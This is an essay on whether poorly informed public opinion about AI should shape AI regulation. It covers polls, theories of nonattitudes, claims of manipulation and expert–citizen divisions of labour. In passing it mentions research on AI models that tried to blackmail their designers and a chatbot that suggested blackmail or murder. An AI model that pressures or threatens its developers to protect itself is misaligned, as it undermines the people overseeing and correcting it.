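# Whether weakly informed public opinion should carry weight in AI policy

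## What the polls report and what it means to give them weight

Surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) have become part of the political argument over how to regulate it. In 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI and wanted stricter rules, although many of them knew little about the technology. Policymakers have to decide how much weight to give these answers when they write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about low-information opinion (the views of people who know few of the relevant facts) and about whether interviewers sometimes get answers from people who had no view before they were asked.

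Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to ban AI systems that surpass human abilities and pause work on other advanced ones. On 2 December 2026 he cited polls on the Senate floor to support his case, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). In January, the heads of Leading the Future, a campaign-spending network whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had warned lawmakers not to be distracted by "demagoguery", according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Others in the industry wondered whether they had just described their product badly. With that suspicion in mind, Renbarger (2026) reviewed 13 polls in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* and found broad, bipartisan demand for oversight.

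### The readings of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults that month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said "very" and 35% "somewhat", which add up to the 73% reported in headlines, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Because the question asks what "could potentially" happen, someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who expects a catastrophe can both answer "somewhat concerned", so the 73% doesn't measure how likely people think the event is. The same respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% supported it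 and 9% opposed it.

Different pollsters' results agree most closely on the speed of AI development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC ran on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question seven months earlier. Its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% "not sure". The "not sure" option seems to have drawn mostly from the "about right" and "too slowly" groups, which suggests that people without a view were not inflating the "too quickly" share. The comparison is loose, though,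 because there was alarming news about AI between the surveys.

In an online poll that ended on 20 September, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead. Asked about slowing AI down, 55% called it a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer. Support for safe and responsible development was therefore 18 points higher than support for slowing AI down, one fairly obvious way to achieve it.

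Between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It found that 65% said too little, 26% about right and 8% too much (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Majorities of both Republicans (53%) and Democrats (77%) said too little, as did 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive. When the centre repeated the question in June and July, 68% said too little, a change within the margin of error.

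Polls from the last quarter of the year point the same way. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 21 October, found that 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% want less. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outside the United States, the evidence is more mixed. In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults on 3–6 November, 59% called the fear of losing control over AI justified and 31% called it exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). By contrast, Renbarger cites survey data in which 84% of respondents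 in China were excited about AI.

Bad sampling does not explain the American figures. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that drew their respondents at random, and left out polls of volunteers who sign up online. In one such opt-in poll, a fifth of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did. All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones, but the levels depended heavily on the options offered. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good. Pew asked whether people were more excited or more concerned and allowed "equally", and the favourable share was 9%. On Annenberg's question about the next ten years, which also had a middle answer, the negative share was only about 40%. A policymaker can rely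 on the direction of these results, but less on the exact percentages.

### Low-information answers and nonattitudes

Surveys offer limited evidence of how much respondents know about AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people can hear a great deal about something without learning how it works. Pew tested 11,004 adults in December 2022 with six questions on where AI is used in everyday life, from spam filters to music recommendations, and three in ten got all six right. That quiz is old and easy, and it did not cover frontier systems.

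Ignorance of this kind would matter less if people held steady views, but many do not. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, when coin-flipping would have produced 10. On one question, about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers would have matched less well after four years than after two. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.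 He called these answers nonattitudes.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that Converse had blamed the public for the faults of the questions. Let ρ be the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's real views, and s the correlation between their real views at two interviews. The correlation between their answers is then r = ρ × s. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.4 after two years and still 0.4 after four. Drifting views would have lowered r, so on Achen's account s must be 1 and ρ must be 0.4, which means that everyone has a fixed view and a vague question measures it badly. Converse's account, in which four people in ten hold fixed views and six guess, predicts the same 0.4, so the pattern that had looked like proof of nonattitudes fits both accounts.

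To choose between these explanations, Achen checked whose answers varied randomly. He found hardly less variation among educated and politically interested people, which is hard to explain if ignorance is the cause. His correction also has a weakness, because it attributes all random variation to the question, including any that comes from people who made up an answer. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman took a middle position, arguing that most people have several half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. That seems the most plausible description of someone who likes a chatbot, fears for their job and has just heard a news item about runaway AI agents.

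Annenberg's survey allows a rough check of how stable opinions about AI are, because 1,241 people answered both the spring and the summer rounds. The centre's full results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres in the respondent's area. Answers about the respondents' own lives were about as stable, with correlations of 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. Some of the change in answers was also real change in opinion, as opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between rounds. But the correlation for expected impact covers only 1,089 people, probably because it leaves out those who were unsure in either round, who are the most likely to have nonattitudes.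 The centre published no such correlation for the question on regulation.

If some respondents to that question had picked at random among "too little", "about right" and "too much", each answer would have received a third of the guesses. Only 8% chose "too much", so at most about 25% of the sample can have been guessing in this way. Without them, the share for "too little" would rise from 65% to about 76%. Random guessing could therefore make such a majority look smaller, but could not create it. The calculation fails if people without a view lean towards whichever answer sounds responsible, because their answers would then favour the same side. With AI in the news, that is a serious possibility.

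More people say they are unsure when a poll asks how government should carry out AI policy. Only 1% of respondents to Annenberg's spring survey had no answer on whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. Part of that gap may come from how each question presented the "not sure" option, but it is large enough to suggest that many people have a view on whether the government should do more and no particular view on how.

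### Four kinds of weight

People who argue over whether a poll should "count" often mean different things by the word. The strongest claim is that a poll is a command, so the government should adopt the policy the majority has asked for. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026), a commentary on the midterm elections, uses the language of command when it gives the incoming Congress a "mandate" for stronger oversight. Low information does the most damage here, because a command has to specify something the government can carry out. In December 2025 Fox News reported that eight in ten voters favoured careful development of AI over rapid advancement, but voters were split on who should oversee it: 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A legislator who wanted to obey these voters could not tell from their answers which bill to write.

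A poll can also mark a limit on what companies or governments may do to people without their consent. The Business Times commentary also makes this argument, objecting that technology firms alone decide which risks the public will bear. Refusing a risk takes less knowledge than designing a policy, just as a patient can decline an operation without being able to propose a better one. But an answer given in a few seconds is a weak form of refusal, and delay also has downsides for the public, such as holding back the benefits to medical research that 57% of Annenberg's spring respondents expected from AI.

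A much more modest way to give a poll weight is to treat it as a reason to put an issue on the agenda, so that legislators hold hearings and ask for options. Respondents don't need technical knowledge for this, only a sincere wish that someone look into the issue. The relevant measure is how AI ranks against other concerns. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority but still ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Politicians may have reason to act before AI ranks higher if they expect latent opinion (the view people would form once the issue became prominent or a policy went wrong) to be harsher than current opinion.

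Finally, polls are evidence, but how good that evidence is depends on the subject. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. They may be wrong, but they know things about their own work that a ministry does not. Answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question about choosing between safety and staying ahead are evidence about values, and respondents know their own values best. They have little to add on the probability that AI escapes human control. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the public may well have picked up much of its alarm from experts. In that case, citing public and expert alarm as separate evidence counts the same concern twice.

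A reader of Quinnipiac's September poll can consistently accept it in some of these senses and reject it in others. A senator who doubts that AI threatens human survival can dismiss the 73% as evidence about the danger and still treat it as a reason to hold hearings. She can read the 86% as a limit and conclude that companies should not release powerful systems that no outsider has checked, because respondents accepted slower development in return. She need not take it as a command to pass any particular bill, since the question did not specify who would write the standards or what they would require. If a colleague cites the poll in favour of halting development altogether, she can point to another of its questions, which offered four options for the pace of AI. On that question, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted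 them to slow down.

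## Identifying the objection when someone dismisses an AI poll

Some people in government and industry reject AI polls outright. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that warn of AI catastrophe and depend on money from a few rich donors. As evidence he cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

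Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks used the same percentages in a different argument. He called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and said that if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, "I worry that we could lose the AI race", as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. In November he had objected to where the public's opinion came from, but in January he objected to what would happen if government acted on it, so someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

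People who dismiss AI polls tend to conflate four claims: that the public is ignorant, that someone has manipulated it, that it is irrationally afraid, and that acting on its wishes would do harm. Each claim needs its own evidence and, if true, would undermine a poll in a different way.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The public is ignorant | A specific false belief, and answers that change when people learn the truth | Discount the answers that rest on that belief |
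| Someone has manipulated the public | A campaign that changed people's minds by misleading them or hiding its sponsor | Discount the opinions that the campaign changed |
| The public is irrationally afraid | Fear that is out of proportion to the danger, or that varies with things unrelated to it | Discount answers about how likely the harm is |
| Acting on its wishes would do harm | An estimate of what a particular policy would cost and prevent | Reject the policy, even if the poll measured opinion correctly |

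### Ignorance and irrational fear

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes the charge of public ignorance specific enough to check. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that people greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centres do, and that firms that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 72% named electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Renbarger's review for Newcomer. If Ng is right about data centres, better information about water might change some of these opponents' minds, but many would still worry about their electricity bills.

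Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the public's general demand for rules, because many experts want them too. In Pew results from April 2025, 56% of AI experts and about six in ten adults worried more about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. The advocacy group Public Citizen included these figures in a compilation of polls, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

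The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bluntly charges that public fear of AI is irrational. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) describes the public conversation about AI as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and compares it to the moral panics that greeted earlier technologies. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a calmer version. It argues that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, so companies and commentators competing for attention keep repeating them.

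An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia gives this some support. Each participant read a story about AI risks and reported their level of concern before and after. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics because readers found them more vivid. A named victim does not make a technology more dangerous, so part of the extra concern was a response to the storytelling. But people also respond more strongly to one person in need than to many, and that doesn't make their concern for the many misplaced.

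Voters' priorities suggest that they are not panicking about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may feel that nothing can be done, or that rent is more urgent. Others probably agreed with a dramatic statement they had hardly thought about, which would make their answers nonattitudes. A critic could more reasonably use this result to argue that the public is poorly informed than that it is hysterical.

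A critic who calls a fear irrational also has to address the danger itself. Sacks tried to do this in August 2025 when he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he reasoned that five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single model looked likely to dominate, though he acknowledged that this could change. Competition does count against the scenario in which one system races ahead of all the others. But it doesn't address the fear of losing a job, and it may worsen the risk of losing control of a system if competing companies cut corners.

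Andreessen has also argued that people who tell pollsters they are panicking about AI go on using it. Their behaviour is relevant, but it is weak evidence of approval. The United States ranks only 24th in AI use, according to Katie Harbath's newsletter *Anchor Change*. Some people also use AI reluctantly. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that a 20-year-old student in North Carolina said she felt she had to learn AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. People can also use a technology and still want it regulated, just as many daily drivers support speed limits.

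### The claim that acting on the polls would do harm

Ng compares AI with nuclear power in his letter. He writes that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, that this fear held back the building of power plants, and that pollution from other energy sources then caused millions of premature deaths. Ng gives no source for the oil companies' role, but the comparison doesn't depend on it, since fear can do the same damage whoever started it.

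The objection does depend on the fear being exaggerated. For nuclear power, researchers can compare deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from coal smoke. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so Ng assumes an answer to the disputed question when he calls concerns about it "overblown". His stronger point is that delay can cause deaths that nobody notices. A poll that covers the dangers of AI but not the cures it might speed up doesn't account for those deaths.

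Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) goes further and claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The word "any" is hard to defend, because it covers a two-week delay in which testers find a fault that would have killed people. Sacks's warning about China is more limited, but he would also need to specify which laws would slow American companies, by how much, and what the country would lose. Some effects of public opposition are already measurable. In 2025, 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion were blocked or delayed, according to figures that Axios took from CNBC. Whether that did harm depends on what the projects would have been worth to the country and to the people living next to them.

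Unlike the other three claims, this one can be true even if every respondent is well informed, calm and independent. So it's an argument against a policy and gives no reason to doubt the poll. An official who relies on this claim should say openly that she is overruling the public, and explain why.

### Testing the manipulation claim

Sacks based his accusation on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who tracks organisations that warn about AI. According to Roytburg, she has mapped hundreds of these groups and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt explained on X how she reached a total of more than $1 billion. Two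 earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it brings them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Those totals include money for studying and reducing the risk as well as publicising it. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and turned to mass audiences only recently. A grant to a university researcher may eventually influence voters, but it isn't a campaign to brainwash them.

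Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing those risks. This answers the charge of doom-mongering but doesn't address whether its money changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly. He said that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested, and that most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss, which are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". He added that a serious risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

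Adelstein's last point is logically sound, since the source of a belief doesn't show that it is false, and people have learned many true things from interested parties. The source still matters to anyone using a poll as evidence, because if respondents are merely repeating a campaign's message, treating their answers as separate evidence counts the campaigners' view twice.

His claim about what people fear mostly holds up. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* lists the public's worries as jobs, electricity rates, the rich getting richer and the environment. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study that exposed over 10,000 people to different accounts of AI. They were more concerned about present harms, such as job loss and disinformation, than about future catastrophes. In its appeals to other funders, Moskovitz's foundation, now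 called Coefficient Giving, instead writes about models that tried to blackmail their designers and about AI making human-caused epidemics more likely.

If donors did pay to frighten the public about extinction, even the critics doubt that it worked. Ng says the extinction message "largely failed", and Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, *AI Panic*, says the same about years of "human extinction" narratives. Campaigners agree. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the grant-making site Manifund, describes little grassroots pressure on policymakers and no mass demonstrations.

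The manipulation claim is more plausible for polls taken after campaigners changed their message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, and other organisations. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They therefore advised campaigning on everyday harms to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They noted that people overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind, and recommended vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be".

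Ng objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI, and his objection fairly applies to this advice. Using a known bias to make people care about a real problem is hard to distinguish from misleading them about its size. The campaigns also have funding. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content, and the British group ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One creator's video about a chatbot that suggested blackmail did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

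But the demand for oversight is older than these campaigns. In a December 2021 poll in Public Citizen's compilation, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, more than seven in ten liberals and conservatives wanted public or government oversight of algorithms. The campaigns could have strengthened that demand since then, but funding totals are not enough to tell by how much. A researcher would have to compare people who saw the campaign material with similar people who did not.

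Sacks's contrast between China and the United States doesn't show that donors made Americans less optimistic about AI. At Davos he observed that optimism was lower in Western countries generally, and the Stanford report behind his figures found more trust in AI across developing countries. American donors are unlikely to explain a pattern that wide. China's government also controls its media, so the 83% figure is a poor measure of what people there think when nobody is trying to influence them.

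By 2026 Sacks was also blaming the industry. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes him saying on a podcast that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". In June, after leaving his White House job, he opposed Senator Sanders's bill to give the government half of AI companies, but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives. According to Fortune (2026), he blamed its appeal on executives who had hyped AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. If the people building AI frightened the public, the donors' role must be smaller than he had claimed.

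OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about a competitor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" just after his company announced a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it, Axios reports. But Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors, and Altman's 2015 warning is hard to dismiss as advertising because he wrote it years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell.

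Critics of the industry have their own manipulation theory. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies that sowed doubt about the dangers of smoking to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks. He thinks talk of catastrophe protects companies from regulation, while Sacks thinks it leads to too much regulation. It is easy to show that someone benefits from a fear, but both theories also need evidence that the fear changed what the public or the government did.

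### Polls and campaigns with a sponsor

Sponsors who favour regulation deserve the same scrutiny. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter rules for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) highlights the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute had asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to inflate support because some respondents agree with whatever they hear. Another statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. 84% agreed, but respondents who accepted only one of the claims had no way to say so.

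The institute's other questions produced lower figures. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but few people in the debate propose no regulation at all. Of respondents, 68% chose a formal review over a "light touch", and 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails. To its credit, the institute published these differences itself.

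The institute drew its sample from volunteer online panels, which can produce very inaccurate results. In 2023 it had paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. That is reassuring about the panels, but YouGov used identical wording, so the check could not reveal a slanted question. Pollsters without a stake get similar results on the main points using their own wording, which is a better test. In May 2026, for example, an Economist/YouGov poll found over 70% saying AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios.

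Public Citizen's compilation mixes independent polls, such as Gallup's and Pew's, with polls by campaigners, including the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute. It opens by saying that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which exaggerates the opposition found in the polls it cites. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, only 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed. In an Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that development needed to slow down, but 76% also felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advances. Most of these respondents seem to want AI with rules.

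Industry money also pays for persuasion. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of the campaign-spending network Leading the Future. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. One sample script warned that China might get personal data "from me and my kids" and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who made videos labelled them as advertisements but did not say who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project excerpts the investigation in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The group campaigns against large technology companies, so its commentary deserves some caution.

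Hiding the sponsor meets one of the conditions for manipulation, but there is no evidence that the videos changed many minds. It would be unfair to say that Build American AI duped the minority in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who put staying ahead of other countries first, and just as unfair to dismiss the majority who chose safety as duped.

The industry also has no single view that could be set against the public's. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks replied in July, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that government should address risks "in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Pirate Wires'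 *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), an article hostile to effective altruism, reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House that month to slow their own companies down. Ng suspects large companies of exaggerating the danger to keep out open-source competitors. He may be right about some of them, but that motive is harder to attribute to employees who stood to get rich if their companies kept growing.

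## Sorting poll questions into goals, facts and regulatory design

A single poll answer can combine a goal, a belief about the facts and a choice of regulatory design. Someone who says the government should test powerful AI systems before release wants to avoid harm. She also assumes that tests can find the dangers, and she prefers testing to other remedies, such as making companies pay for damage afterwards. She needs no training to know that she wants to avoid harm, but she may be wrong about what tests can find.

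### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens could do little of this work. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he wrote that people react to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to see, and he wanted bureaus of experts to supply officials with organised facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he gave citizens an even smaller role. He thought they could not judge the substance of a policy, but in a crisis they could notice which side refused to submit its claims to open inquiry and support the other side.

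The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared the citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He warned that experts who lose touch with the public stop knowing what people need and become a class with private interests.

Dewey's comparison works well for a translator who has lost clients to AI, but less well for catastrophic risk, because nobody has felt that harm yet. Citizens can still say how much such a harm would matter to them and what they would give up to avoid it.

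### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed a modern version of this division in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). Citizens choose society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. Parties assemble packages of aims, voters choose among them, and legislators bargain over which aims to pursue. Officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims. Christiano argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if officials and experts pursue the chosen aims faithfully. On this view, voters should decide how much medical progress to give up for a lower risk of losing control of AI, and experts should work out whether licensing developers would lower that risk.

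The division spares citizens from doing policy research, which is a full-time job that most people don't have time for. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that self-interested voters have little reason to study policy anyway, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. But people learn about their own values and interests through ordinary life.

Christiano also thinks the division treats people as equals. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) concedes that some people may judge values better than others, but says there is no public standard for identifying them. A state that gave them extra power over aims would have to select them by a disputed test, and everyone else would have good reason to think their own interests counted for less. People's backgrounds and interests shape their theories about means less than their choices of aims, so people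 lose less by leaving those theories to specialists.

Citizens still lose something if the specialists pursue their own ends, and they can't check most of the work themselves. Christiano would rely on four safeguards: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. Solidarity means that people trust experts who share their aims or background, as members of a party or patients with the same disease often do. Overlapping understanding connects specialists to politicians through people who know part of each field. For example, an AI researcher and a senator's aide may share no expertise, but a government analyst who understands both safety testing and legislation can warn the aide when the researcher's claims look wrong. Competition gives rivals a reason to expose bad science, and sanctions such as losing office give politicians a reason to avoid it. Christiano acknowledges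 that the evidence for whether such a system can work is incomplete.

Christiano at first thought it was enough for officials to pursue the public's aims, whether or not the public knew they were doing so. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that someone is pursuing their aims. In *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015), she calls his model "reliability democracy" because it depends on mechanisms that reliably put expert knowledge to use. He thinks these mechanisms can also give citizens grounds for confidence, because rival experts will raise the alarm when a party relies on seriously deficient science. But in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Christiano adds that affluent and educated people tend to be better informed about politics, so this confidence may be unequally spread.

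AI policy has given citizens few grounds for trust. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared public consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 submissions. Officials did not appear responsive to the submissions. A few hundred volunteers do not represent a country, so these officials may still have served the public's aims, but the public had no way to tell. Aaronson and Moreno also note that governments rely on AI experts who often work for or have ties to companies that sell AI. This weakens solidarity, the safeguard that matters most when outsiders can't follow the technical argument.

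### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

If everyday life teaches people more about aims than about means, they should have clearer preferences about the purpose of AI rules than about who makes them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides a partial test, although its survey was designed to answer other questions. The survey covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

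They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features that the researchers combine at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- **Objective:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
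- **Mode:** government authorities or technology firms develop the rules.
- **Level:** the rules are national or international.

One proposal might combine safety, technology firms and international rules, while the other combined innovation, government and national rules. Someone who wanted both safety and government control would have to give up one of them. A single choice doesn't reveal which feature decided it. But because chance determined the combinations, the other features balance out over many choices, and the researchers can isolate the effect of each one. For the objective, the calculation is:

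gap = share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen

This gap was about 12 points across all seven countries, roughly four times as large as the gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the second option, and brackets mark gaps that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

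| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

These gaps understate the preferences behind them. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so the objective couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. With the same adjustment, they chose government over technology firms only about 52.5% of the time. Respondents also picked whichever proposal came first in 55.8% of pairs, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than who would write the rules. Random ordering keeps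 this habit from distorting the results, but the habit suggests that many people had only weak views on design.

The preference for safety also varied less across uses of AI than the preference for government did. It ranged from 11.8 points in policing to 13.7 in warfare, while the preference for government was 4.6 points in policing and close to zero in the workplace. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint, so people leaned towards supporting AI rules of almost any design.

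### Whether people hold firmer views on goals

The pooled results fit Christiano's division, but the results from China and India do not. To Chinese respondents, who wrote the rules mattered about eight times as much as the rules' purpose, and Indian respondents had a clear preference only on the level. Support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, at 5.59 out of 7. People there evidently wanted rules, but not mainly for safety, so asking only whether AI "requires regulation" can't show what people want the regulation for.

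A small gap can also result from strong but opposing views. If half of the respondents always chose government and the other half always chose firms, the gap would be zero even though nobody had any doubts. Similarly, China's preference for national rules partly offset South Africa's preference for international ones. Respondents who would give up some sovereignty to solve global problems clearly preferred international rules, while those who wouldn't had almost no preference.

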